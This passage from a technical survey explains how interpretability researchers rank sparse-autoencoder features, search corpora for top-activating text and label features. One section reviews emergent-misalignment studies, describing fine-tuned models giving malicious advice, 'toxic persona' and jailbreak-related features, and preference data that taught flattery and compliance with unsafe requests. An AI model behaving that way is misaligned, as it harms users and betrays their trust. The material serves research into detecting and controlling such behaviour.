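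Negative prompts were especially important for images, because some features fired strongly on many pictures regardless of what they showed. Templeton and colleagues removed the features active on a picture of Taylor Swift, then ranked the rest by their response to a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first, followed by two features for San Francisco places and phone numbers, then one for landmarks and nature trails. This method filtered out features common to many images, but not features for San Francisco in general. A picture of another San Francisco landmark would be a better negative prompt for removing those.

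A strict filter, which keeps only features that fire on every relevant prompt and no negative ones, works badly on large sets. A good feature that fires on 80% of the relevant prompts has a 51% chance of passing three of them and an 11% chance of passing ten. The filter also removes the feature if a single negative prompt happens to touch on the concept. Templeton and colleagues instead fitted a linear classifier to a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code, which weights each feature by how well it helps to distinguish the two. This led them to feature 1M/570621, which responds to security vulnerabilities.

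### Ranking by contrast

A simpler way to tolerate exceptions is to compare how often each feature fires in two collections of text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and a dictionary of 65,536 features, and counted the share of documents in which each feature fired. To compare a target collection with several others, they took the target's share and subtracted the highest share among the others. A feature that fires in 60% of the target's documents, and in 10% and 55% of the documents in two other collections, scores only 5 points.

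This method was used to compare the answers of xAI's Grok-4 with those of nine other models. The leading hypothesis was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often, and a language model that judged the answers put the difference at 20 percentage points. Counting the documents in which a feature fires avoids the problem of activation scale, but it misses any feature that fires in both collections but more strongly in one.

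*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* uses activation strength instead, and two contrasts instead of one. Its subject is the tendency of small chat models to fall back on the same few words when they answer open questions about themselves. The study sampled 100 responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct to each of 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones on subjects such as recipes and car repair. It sorted them into three pools:

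- **Pool A:** 1,633 introspective responses that contain at least one of eight words, including "consciousness" and "reality"
- **Pool B:** the other 367 introspective responses
- **Pool C:** 1,994 practical responses, without the few that contained any of the eight words

If $\bar a_A$ is the list of mean feature activations over pool A, and likewise for B and C, the score of feature $f$ is

$$s_f = \tfrac12\Big[z(\bar a_A-\bar a_B)_f + z(\bar a_A-\bar a_C)_f\Big].$$

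Here $z$ is the z-score taken over all the features of the dictionary, which puts the two contrasts on one scale.

A single contrast between prompts is not enough to isolate a concept. For example, one hypothetical feature responds to philosophical vocabulary and another to any answer about oneself.

| Feature | Mean in A | Mean in B | Mean in C | A − B | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical vocabulary | 8 | 1 | 0.2 | 7 | 7.8 |
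| Answers about oneself | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

Using only the contrast with practical responses would rank the second feature first. Suppose that, over the dictionary, the differences between A and B and between A and C both have a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 respectively. The first feature then scores $(14+7.8)/2 = 10.9$ and the second $(1+9.5)/2 = 5.25$, so the first correctly ranks higher.

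A one-sided feature can still rank high when the two z-scores are averaged. A feature with z-scores of 30 and 0 averages 15 and outranks one with 12 and 12. Ranking by the smaller z-score would prevent this. The pools also affect the ranking, because features for the words that define pool A will rank high. The top feature on Qwen was number 29108, which the study labels "philosophy-of-mind".

### Why some features pass by chance

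A dictionary has so many features that some will separate two small sets of prompts by luck. If five prompts contain a concept and five don't, there are 252 ways to choose which five get a feature's highest activations. A feature unrelated to the concept therefore has a 1 in 252 chance of activating more strongly on all five concept prompts than on any of the others, and among 16,384 such features, about 65 would do so on average. With ten prompts on each side, there are 184,756 ways, and the expected number falls to 0.09. Real sparse features produce fewer perfect separations than this because they are often zero on most of the prompts, but the risk remains with small sets.

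A permutation test measures how large a difference can arise by chance. *Steering grids* randomly reassigned its responses to pools of the original sizes 200 times, and each time recorded the largest difference between A and C for any feature. These maxima averaged 1.43, with 95% of them between 0.60 and 3.34. The largest difference with the real pools was 31.55, higher than in any permutation. Because each maximum is taken over all features in the dictionary, the comparison accounts for the number of features tested.

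The test used raw differences, and the largest belonged to feature 32345, which is only 15th in the combined ranking. Feature 29108 has a smaller raw difference of 11.87, still far above the range that chance produced.

According to the permutation test, the difference between the pools is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test can't be used to determine which difference between the pools a feature responds to, and the pools differ in much besides philosophical content. Shuffling individual responses also separates the 100 answers to each prompt, which resemble one another. A test that reassigned whole prompts would be stricter.

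The bootstrap checks whether the ranking depends on a few unusual responses. The study drew new pools of the same sizes by sampling responses with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all, and recomputed the ranking 500 times. The 12 leading concept-specific features were in the top 50 every time. Feature 29108 had a 95% interval of ranks 1 to 2, while feature 4405, labelled "wonder/cosmos", ranged from 3 to 22, so it is reliably near the top but its exact rank is uncertain. The bootstrap cannot detect a bias that affects all the responses, because every resample would have the same bias.

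### Testing each feature separately

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an automated system that includes FeatureFinder, which tests each feature separately for significance. FeatureFinder first groups prompts with similar feature activations. For each group, it then applies the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all prompts by a feature's activation and measures whether those in the group tend to rank higher. The test uses only the order of the activations, so one very large activation cannot determine the result as it can with a difference of means.

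The tests produce one p-value per feature, the probability of a separation at least that strong if the feature were unrelated to the group. FeatureFinder corrects these with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features kept. With $m$ features and a limit of $\alpha$, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

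$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and keeps the first $k$ features. This is more lenient than comparing every feature with the largest chance difference, because it accepts a few false discoveries in return for missing fewer real ones.

The correction also affects how many prompts a search needs. FeatureFinder uses $\alpha=0.001$, so no feature can pass with five prompts on each side, where even a perfect separation has a one-sided p-value of $1/252$, or about 0.004. With ten on each side, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0000054, but in a dictionary of 16,384 features, at least 89 would have to separate the prompts perfectly for any of them to pass.

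Features must also show a large enough difference, including a Cohen's d above 0.3, which means that the group means differ by at least 0.3 standard deviations. A language model then judges whether the remaining candidates are specific and relevant. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report these counts for features of language families in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Language family | Passed the statistical tests | Kept by the language model | Share kept |
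|---|---|---|---|
| Semitic | 3,394 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Romance | 2,453 | 18 | 0.7% |
| East Asian | 1,182 | 7 | 0.6% |
| Germanic | 753 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Slavic | 571 | 8 | 1.4% |

Of 8,353 candidates, 69 survived. If the correction worked as intended, only about eight candidates would be chance hits, so chance can't explain most of the rejections. Prompts in Hebrew and English differ in script, punctuation and much else, and a feature can respond to any of these differences without being a useful feature for a language. The language model may also have rejected some good features.

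Another weakness is that FeatureFinder forms its groups from the same activations that it later tests. Grouping similar prompts already creates differences between the groups, so the p-values will tend to be too small. Testing the features on new prompts would avoid this.

### A full case: features of emergent misalignment

The same kind of contrast can compare two models on identical prompts. Researchers have used it to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (a short further round of training) on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious in general. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code or give wrong car-repair advice may suggest robbing a bank to someone who needs money.

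Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features involved in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a dictionary of 2.1 million features from a middle layer. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts, such as "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?", and computed the change in each feature's average activation.
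2. They averaged this change over nine misaligned models, each trained on obviously wrong answers in a different domain, and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.
4. They retrieved the web texts and chats that activated each of the ten most, read them with the help of a language model, and wrote labels.

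The feature with the strongest effect was #10, named for having the tenth-largest rise. Its top web texts were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chats, it activated on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), particularly those that asked the model to play a persona. Wang and colleagues labelled it "toxic persona". Six of the other nine features related to sarcasm or similar tones, with labels such as "sarcastic advice" and "scathing review".

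The ten features ranked between 10th and 573rd by increase in activation, and only four were in the top 200. The contrast was therefore useful for reducing 2.1 million features to 1,000, but it was a poor guide to which of those 1,000 mattered.

The 44 prompts were chosen to bring out bad behaviour, which might have favoured features for villains. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data, without those prompts. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100.

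OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also looked at the bottom of the ranking, the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Many of those that could restore good behaviour when steered had labels about answering questions or giving advice. Activation fell most for feature #-1, and the web texts that activated it most strongly were instructions and explanations.

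That label alone would have missed much of what activates #-1. In chats, the feature fired most strongly at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it was the most active feature in the dictionary. It also ranked ninth among the features more active when the model answered as the assistant than as the user. OpenAI therefore called it the "assistant persona" feature. Skipping the chat template's tokens is sensible when ranking features on an ordinary prompt, but here it would have hidden the feature's strongest activations.

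A replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two open chat models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, ranked features by direction. It took the average change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ in the model's activity at the last token before the answer, and scored each feature by the cosine similarity between that change and its decoder vector:

$$s_f = \cos(\boldsymbol{\delta}, \mathbf{v}_f).$$

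The 200 highest-scoring features out of 131,072 went on to the second lookup. The original model processed 500,000 chats and 500,000 samples of pretraining text, and each feature was interpreted from the 20 chats and 20 pretraining samples that activated it most. In layer 11 of Llama, the list included feature 87027, which responded to jailbreaks that ask for an evil persona, feature 16205, which responded to emotional manipulation, and feature 110281, which responded to requests for nonsense. Feature 127533 fired just before discriminatory quotations, often on the opening quotation mark. It may have ranked high because the comparison used only activations at the token before the answer, where a feature that anticipates the coming text is likely to be active.

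Many of the features of interest also became more active after fine-tuning on *good* medical advice, though by less, so some of the increase comes from fine-tuning itself. For example, suppose a feature's average activation is 1.0 in the original model, 1.8 after fine-tuning on good advice and 2.3 after fine-tuning on bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice raised it by 1.3, but only 0.5 of that is specific to the bad advice.

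*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) made the stricter comparison in four open models. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice from the same domain, then ranked features by the difference between the copies. Most of the top 200 features still had no apparent connection with alignment and responded to things such as particular tokens or conversation structure. The researchers read the labels and picked about 30 candidates per model, preferring those that ranked high in several of the three domains (medicine, law and security).

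To check whether reading the labels had helped, Vetter and colleagues drew 50 random features from the same top-200 lists for three of the models. Steering with the chosen features produced misaligned answers at average rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with at most 0.2% for the random ones. In a permutation test that allowed for differences between models, the probability of such a gap arising by chance was below 0.1%. The labels therefore added information that the ranking lacked, but they were unreliable for any single feature, since only 25 of the 126 candidates in all four models induced misalignment.

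### Contrasts in training data

Researchers can also make this comparison before training, to predict what a model will learn from a dataset. Jiang and colleagues used features to search the data that trained the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu-3 model to follow instructions. They found that maths prompts in a special format appeared with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and that the model had learned to add the phrase when a prompt used that format.

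*Anatomy of Post-Training* makes such a search systematic for preference data, in which each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen ones. The study's prompt-conditioned pipeline looks for kinds of prompt on which the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in an unusual way:

1. For each example, record every feature's maximum activation on the prompt, and the difference between its maxima on the chosen and the rejected response.
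2. Group features that tend to be active on the same prompts into prompt clusters, and features whose differences vary together into response clusters. This brings together features that a large dictionary has split.
3. For each prompt cluster $k$, select the set $S_k$ of examples whose prompts express it most strongly.
4. For each response cluster $m$, compare these examples with all the others.

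If $u_{i,m}$ is the difference between the chosen and the rejected response of example $i$ along response cluster $m$, the comparison is

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i\in S_k} u_{i,m} - \operatorname*{mean}_{i\notin S_k} u_{i,m}.$$

Suppose the response cluster represents refusals. If the average difference is 0.5 on requests for dangerous help and 0.1 elsewhere, then $\Delta=0.4$, and training on the data teaches the model to refuse where it should. The same $\Delta$ on harmless requests for advice would be a sign that the model will learn to refuse too much. An average over the whole dataset would not distinguish these cases. Subtracting the average elsewhere also removes differences that occur throughout the data, such as any that could arise because chosen responses are longer.

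To test its predictions, the study trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, an open preference dataset, and measured how the features in the model's responses changed. The prompt-conditioned predictions explained 58% of the variance in the observed changes ($R^2$ = 0.58). A companion method starts from response clusters and searches for the parts of the dataset that favour or disfavour them. It splits the data in half and keeps only effects with the same sign in both halves. Its predictions reached an $R^2$ of 0.9.

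The lower figure is understandable, because a prompt cluster often covers only about 0.1% of the data and may hardly affect the trained model. The prompt-conditioned method still found some specific behaviors that the model later acquired, such as flattering users who proposed speculative physics and adding links to answers on sensitive topics. The companion method found many chosen responses that complied with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score fell after training. These training results are better evidence than a significance test on the dataset alone, because training could have shown the predictions to be wrong.

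## How are the text sequences that activate a feature found?

The second lookup takes a (layer, feature) pair and returns the passages in a text collection, the search corpus, on which that feature fires most strongly. A dictionary does not store these passages. Its encoder can compute a feature's activation on any given text but cannot find the texts that activate a given feature, so finding the strongest examples requires running the model on the whole corpus. This run takes the same amount of compute whether the search tracks one feature or a million, so researchers usually search for all features at once and store the results.

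### The algorithm

The search reads the corpus once and keeps a short list of the best examples so far for every feature.

```
for each feature j:                  # j is a (layer, feature) pair
    top[j]  = empty min-heap with room for N entries
    band[j] = one small empty sample for each activation band

for each sequence s in the corpus:
    run the model on s and save the activity at every layer
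    encode the activity with each layer's dictionary
    for each feature j that fires in s:
        a = highest activation of j in s, ignoring special tokens
        d, t = document and token position where it occurs
        if top[j] has room:
            insert (a, d, t)
        else if a > smallest activation in top[j]:
            replace that entry with (a, d, t)
        offer (a, d, t) to the sample for a's band

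for each feature j:
    sort top[j] from strongest to weakest
    remove near-duplicates
    cut a window of text around each position t
```

A min-heap is a list arranged so that its smallest entry is easy to find. Suppose the heap holds $N=3$ entries and a feature's highest activations in six successive sequences are 4, 9, 2, 7, 3 and 8. The first three fill the heap. The 7 then replaces the 2, the 3 is too small to enter, and the 8 replaces the 4, which leaves 7, 8 and 9.

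Each sequence can supply only one entry in a feature's list of examples. Without this rule, 20 words from one recipe could fill the whole list for a feature that activates on cooking terms. A document split into ten sequences can still supply ten entries, so a stricter search would allow only one per document.

Differences in scale between features complicate a ranking of features but do not affect the ranking of a single feature's sequences. Multiplying all of the feature's activations by the length of its decoder vector, or dividing them by its corpus maximum, leaves its sequences in the same order.

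### Duplicates and windows

Web text datasets contain many copies of licence notices, cookie warnings and product descriptions. If 15 of a feature's 20 entries are copies of one notice, removing the extra copies leaves only six examples. The heap must therefore hold more entries than the number of final examples wanted.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) avoids this loss by removing duplicate texts from the corpus before the search. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which trains a model to describe features, removes duplicates after the search. It treats two snippets as the same if they differ only in capitalization or spacing, and keeps up to 12 distinct snippets per feature.

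Both methods miss copies that differ in a date or a name. A looser test divides the number of distinct five-token runs that two snippets share by the number that occur in either. A snippet of 37 tokens has 33 such runs. Changing one token in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 28 runs out of 38, a similarity of 0.74. A threshold of 0.5 would catch the pair. Recording how many copies the search removed is useful because a feature whose examples are all copies of one notice may be specific to that notice.

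A reader sees only a window of the text that activates a feature. *SAEVerbalizer* takes up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak activation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used 32-token examples in which the activating tokens could be anywhere. They found this length enough for most features, but expected it to work badly for features that depend on longer passages.

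Cutting the text before the model reads it can stop a feature from firing, whereas cutting it afterwards only removes context from the examples. Paulo and colleagues ran the model on 256 tokens at a time and then took shorter excerpts as examples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a study of how stable feature explanations are, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) truncated every sequence to 32 tokens before running the model. A feature that responds to the end of a quotation opened 100 tokens earlier would fire in the 256-token run, even if the excerpt left out the start of the quotation. It would not fire on the 32-token sequence, because the model would never have read the start.

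Because the heap stores addresses instead of text, researchers can change the window later without repeating the search. Showing how strongly the feature fires on neighbouring tokens requires running the model again, since the heap holds only the peak activation. After choosing 256 transcoder features to display, Mazur and colleagues reran the image model on only the retained prompts and recorded the activation at every position. This second pass is efficient for a few hundred features, but for all the features of a large dictionary, the retained sequences could make up most of the corpus.

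### Keeping weaker examples

The heap keeps only the top $N$ activations, so it discards nearly all of a common feature's activations. Neuronpedia lists a feature in layer 1 of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that fires on 33.5% of tokens. At that rate, the 2.1 million tokens in the site's standard search would contain about 700,000 activations, and a list of 20 would keep fewer than one in 30,000.

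Studying what a feature does at lower activations requires a separate sample, which the search has to collect in the same pass because the positions of the weaker activations are lost afterwards. Finding them again in random text would take a lot of computation, since a feature may fire on only one token in 10,000, and only some of those activations fall in the range of interest.

Templeton and colleagues sampled examples at random from bands of equal width between zero and each feature's maximum. But the maximum isn't known until the search is over. One solution is to fix the width in advance. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) sampled from bands 0.5 wide while going through FineWeb, a public collection of web text. A fixed width suits some features better than others. At 0.5, a feature with a maximum of 300 would have 600 bands, and one with a maximum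 of 0.4 would have a single band. Fewer bands are needed if they double in width, since ten of them cover the range from 0.5 to 512.

Reservoir sampling gives every activation in a band the same chance of selection, even though the total number is not known in advance. To keep five examples, it stores the first five, then adds the $i$-th activation with probability $5/i$, replacing a stored example chosen at random. The 100th activation, for example, has a 5% chance of being added.

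Such samples are useful beyond labelling. To measure the side effects of steering a feature, *Pre-Intervention Prediction* combined the feature's top-activating contexts with random ones and some where it fired weakly or not at all. Steering often happens on texts that do not naturally activate the feature, so measurements on the top examples alone could be misleading.

### Memory and running time

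Take a model with 26 layers and a dictionary of 16,384 features at each, or 425,984 features in all. An entry can fit in 12 bytes: four each for the activation, the document number and the token position. With 20 entries per feature, the heaps need

$$26 \times 16{,}384 \times 20 \times 12 \approx 102\ \text{million bytes},$$

or 102 MB. Ten doubling bands with five examples each would add 256 MB. An ordinary laptop could hold both.

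Storing every nonzero activation instead takes far more space. For 16,384 sequences of 128 tokens, with 60 active features per layer and eight bytes for each feature number and value, the total is

$$16{,}384 \times 128 \times 26 \times 60 \times 8 \approx 26\ \text{billion bytes},$$

or 26 GB. The full record also grows with the corpus. At ten million tokens it would reach 125 GB, while the heaps would still take 102 MB. In return, a full record can answer questions that nobody thought of before the run, such as which features tend to fire together.

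Updating the heaps takes little time. If sequences arrive in random order, the $i$-th sequence in which a feature fires has a probability of $N/i$ of being among the best $N$ so far. The expected number of insertions after $n$ such sequences is therefore

$$N + \sum_{i=N+1}^{n}\frac{N}{i} \approx N\left(1+\ln\frac{n}{N}\right).$$

A feature that fires in 1,000 sequences causes about 98 insertions into a heap of 20, and each of the other sequences needs only one comparison. Running the model and the encoders takes nearly all the time.

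### Large searches and stored results

*CLT-Forge*, the software library by Draye and colleagues, divides the search for top sequences between processors by feature. Each processor holds some of the encoder vectors, computes their activations over a stream of about ten million tokens, and updates its lists of top sequences directly on the graphics processor (GPU). In the same pass, it collects the tokens on which each feature fires most and, optionally, information such as the language of the text. To avoid writing millions of small files, each processor writes to its own database, keyed by layer and feature number, and the library merges the databases at the end.

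The search needs only a dictionary's encoders. This matters most for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because its encoders hold a small share of its parameters. Draye and colleagues' CLT for Llama-3.2-1B has about a million features, and each takes a vector of 2,048 numbers as input. Its encoders therefore have about 2.1 billion parameters, roughly a tenth of the total, and its decoders account for most of the rest.

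Running the largest models is harder. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activity from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, over three billion tokens. Goodfire modified SGLang, a program for serving a model to many users at high speed. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines needed about six hours. The compressed activity took up about 33 TB because Goodfire had to save the vectors themselves to train a dictionary.

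When a dictionary already exists, a search can encode each vector and then discard it. At 14,000 tokens per second, one such machine would process ten million tokens in about 12 minutes, plus encoding time. Searching a modest corpus is therefore practical even for a very large model.

High-speed serving makes it harder to track where each activation came from. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long batch and splits long texts into chunks that it processes separately. Goodfire's software therefore saves a sequence number and token offsets with the activations, and uses them to reassemble each text. If a peak falls on token 300 of a document's third chunk, and each chunk has 4,096 tokens, its position in the document is $2\times4{,}096+300=8{,}492$. An error in this step would attach a correct activation to the wrong passage, and the feature might then seem to have no clear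 meaning to someone reading the examples.

For many published dictionaries, someone has already run the search and stored the results. Neuronpedia displays examples for each feature and offers them for bulk download, and *SAEVerbalizer* took its examples from there. Draye and colleagues also mention Paulo and colleagues' Delphi library and Callum McDougall's feature visualiser. Looking up a feature's examples in a stored collection takes seconds, but the user is limited to that collection's corpus, sequence length and number of examples.

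### Earlier versions of the search

The method is older than sparse dictionaries. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects early studies of single units in neural networks with the neuron doctrine, the view that individual neurons are the basic units of the nervous system. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined an image classifier made of feature maps, each of which applies one pattern detector across the whole image. They found the nine strongest activations of each map in a set of images not used for training, and showed each image patch next to a projection of its activation back onto the pixels. The patches for one map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background.

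Later studies applied the search to text. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, ran all the training sentences through translation and classification models again and kept those with the highest mean activation for each unit. One unit's top sentences contained "legal", "law" and "legislative". To check which words mattered, they filled artificial sentences with copies of a single word or phrase and measured the unit's response. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, used the method on the MLPs of a 16-layer language model, whose neurons they described as "keys" that detect patterns in the input. For each of 160 keys, they computed the activation on every beginning of every training sentence. For "I love dogs", these were "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Graduate students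 then read the 25 beginnings that activated each key most. They found at least one recurring pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, which is consistent with neurons being polysemantic. Dictionary research used the same search for features instead of neurons.

### Three meanings of "training sequences"

Geva and colleagues could search their model's entire training set because it was WikiText-103, a public collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia. Researchers can rarely do this for a current model. The "training sequences" that a paper reports retrieving may come from the model's pretraining data, the data used to train the dictionary, or a public collection that stands in for one of them.

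Most companies do not publish their pretraining data, even when they release the model. The data can also take too long to search. A large model may train on ten trillion tokens, which would take Goodfire's ten machines more than two years to search. Templeton and colleagues, who worked at the company that trained Claude 3 Sonnet, also used public data for their examples. They searched Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and the Pile, a mixture of web text, code, papers and other sources, excluding the Pile's "books3" collection of books.

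They pointed out that the two collections contain none of the conversations between a human and an assistant on which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude, so the examples may not clearly show features that concern such conversations. OpenAI's "assistant persona" feature illustrates what a search without chats can miss, since its top web texts were mostly instructions and explanations.

The dictionary's training data are easier to obtain, since interpretability researchers usually choose them from public collections. Paulo and colleagues searched a sample of RedPajama-v2, a public web collection they had also used to train their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Llama 3.1 8B. They used the same sample for Gemma 2 9B, although its SAEs had been trained on different data. Neuronpedia's transcoders for Qwen3-4B were trained on the "uncopyrighted" version of the Pile, which the site also searches for examples.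 These passages were not necessarily part of Qwen's pretraining data.

A dictionary's training data are the natural place to look for what a feature responds to, because every live feature developed in response to something in them. Finding what the model itself learned from requires searching its pretraining data.

### Settings in use

Published searches vary widely in size and in how much they keep.

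| Source | Model | Search corpus | Size and examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | The Pile and Common Crawl | Top 20 texts per feature |
| Neuronpedia | Qwen3-4B, with transcoders | The Pile, uncopyrighted version | 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens |
| Mazur and colleagues | FLUX.1[schnell] | Prompts for generating images | 100,000 prompts; top 5 per feature |
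| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B | RedPajama-v2 | 10 million tokens; 40 examples shown per feature |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B | The Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code | 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each; top 10 per feature |
| Geva and colleagues | 16-layer language model | Its whole training set | Top 25 sentence beginnings per neuron |

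The number of examples to keep is a fairly minor choice, because a larger heap takes little extra memory. Keeping 100 entries instead of 20 in the model with 26 layers would take 511 MB. Researchers could then choose among strong examples later, as van der Ben and colleagues did when they repeatedly drew ten sequences from each feature's top 100.

Sequence length has more serious consequences. The Qwen3-4B transcoders have a listed context size of 8,192 tokens, but Neuronpedia's search uses prompts of 128 tokens, which are too short to show that a feature tracks something over several pages of text.

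Mazur and colleagues' search differs from the others because their model generates images, and some of its features activate on patches of the image instead of words. The search can therefore return a prompt because the generated image contains something the prompt doesn't mention, such as a reflection or a shadow.

### Features without examples

Some features never fire during a search, and others fire too rarely to fill their heaps. If a feature fires independently on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the probability that it never fires in a corpus of $T$ tokens is

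$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}.$$

A feature that fires on one token in a million has a 12% chance of not firing in Neuronpedia's 2.1 million tokens, but almost no chance of not firing in ten million. It would have to fire at least twice per million tokens on average to fill a list of 20 examples from ten million tokens. Real activations cluster in particular documents, so the true requirements are higher.

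Paulo and colleagues counted these features in two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, one with about 131,000 features per layer and one smaller. Each search covered ten million tokens, and the percentages are averages over layers. The last column includes features that never fired.

| Features per layer | Corpus | Context length | Never fired | Fired 200 times or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 15% | 30% |
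| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | 5% | – |
| 131,000 | The Pile, uncopyrighted version | 256 | 1% | 15% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | – | about 10% |

In a layer of 131,000 features, 15%, or nearly 20,000, had no examples. Most of these features were not dead, since changing the corpus to the Pile, which Paulo and colleagues consider closer to the SAE's training data, reduced the number to about 1,300. Keeping the original corpus but using contexts of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, reduced the original number by two thirds, presumably because some features respond only to things that occur well into a text.

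The smaller dictionary had far fewer rare features. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger one learned more features specific to its training data. A search corpus that works well for a small dictionary may therefore work poorly for a large one trained on the same model.

Given these results, some features reported as dead could be features for very rare subjects. Templeton and colleagues counted 65% of the features in their largest dictionary as dead, but a longer search, or one through more suitable text, might find text that activates some of them.

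In a small corpus, even a feature that does fire may have too few activating sequences to fill a top-ten list. Van der Ben and colleagues searched 320,000 tokens from each of their four collections. Of 300 features sampled from the Pythia-160M dictionary, 258 fired on the Pile above a minimum strength, and 190 did so on all four collections. Of the 258, 143 had ten activating sequences in the Pile. For the other 115, the "top ten" contained every activating sequence the search had found, sometimes only one.

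## How is a label written and scored from those sequences?

The display for a feature usually shows its top-activating sequences, a histogram of its activations and a list of output tokens it promotes. Colour marks where the feature fires in each sequence, so a reader can tell whether it responds to one word, a phrase or the whole passage. Templeton and colleagues use white for no activation and orange for the strongest.

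The histogram counts how often the feature fires at each strength, leaving out the zeros. It shows how much of the feature's activity the examples represent. If the maximum is 40 and nine in ten activations are below 10, twenty passages with peaks near 40 represent only a small part of the distribution.

The promoted tokens come from the decoder vector $\mathbf{v}_f$ and need no example texts. Multiplying it by $\mathbf{W}_U$, the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits, gives one number per token:

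$$\mathbf{g}_f = \mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{v}_f.$$

The largest entries belong to the tokens whose scores the feature raises most, and the smallest to those it lowers most. This shortcut, called the logit lens, ignores every layer after the feature's own, so its results are often noisy for early layers. It can still help when the examples don't make the feature's role clear. In a 2024 blog post, the non-profit research group EleutherAI described a feature in a Pythia model that fired on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The tokens it promoted most were "her", "she" and "herself".

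### Testing a label by hand: the code-error feature

A pattern in the examples is only a first guess, which researchers can check by writing new text that could prove it wrong. Templeton and colleagues did this with feature 1M/1013764 of Claude 3 Sonnet. They began with a short Python function that adds two numbers but misspells the variable "right" as "rihgt". The feature fired almost continuously from the misspelling onwards, which suggested several labels.

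| Possible label | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in Python | The same misspelling in C and Scheme, two other programming languages | Fired |
| Typos in general | "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions in English | Did not fire |
| Typos in code | Division by zero, and a function called with an invalid input | Fired |

Each result ruled out a label that had fitted everything before it. The dataset examples then widened the label further, as they included array overflows, writing to a null pointer, adding a string to an integer, and asserting that 1 equals 2. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, but not that it covers all of them. They suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

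They also checked the label by steering. When they gave the model correct code and held the feature at three times its maximum activation, the model wrote an error message for an error that wasn't there. When they gave it the faulty function and held the feature at minus five times its maximum, the model gave the result that the function would have returned without the misspelling. With one more Python input prompt at the end of the text, the model rewrote the function correctly, although this result depended on the exact wording of the text.

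Pairs of texts that differ in one respect are especially informative. Another feature, 1M/697189, fires on the function name "bar" if the function adds its inputs, but not if it multiplies them. It also fires if "bar" only calls another function that does the adding. The highlighted names have nothing in common as words, so a reader who looked only at them would probably miss the pattern.

### What an explainer model receives

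A researcher can't write test programs for millions of features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label GPT-2's neurons. A model in this role, called the explainer, receives text examples with some indication of where the unit fired and returns a short description.

Later systems changed the format of the examples and added other evidence.

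| System | How the prompt marks activations | Examples | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | One token per line, followed by a tab and its activation | Text with activations for every token | – |
| EleutherAI | Delimiters around the active tokens, as in `he was <<over the moon>> to find` | Strongest, random or mixed | Optional activation values, promoted tokens and reasoning steps |
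| Neuronpedia | The peak token, listed separately | 24 tokens around each peak | Ten promoted tokens |
| Zhuo and colleagues | The strongest tokens and their values, listed after each text | Five strongest and five random contexts | Ten promoted and ten suppressed tokens; the feature's layer |

The delimiters let the explainer read ordinary sentences instead of columns of tokens and numbers. For features that fire on many tokens, EleutherAI can also mark only tokens whose activation is above a chosen share of the example's maximum.

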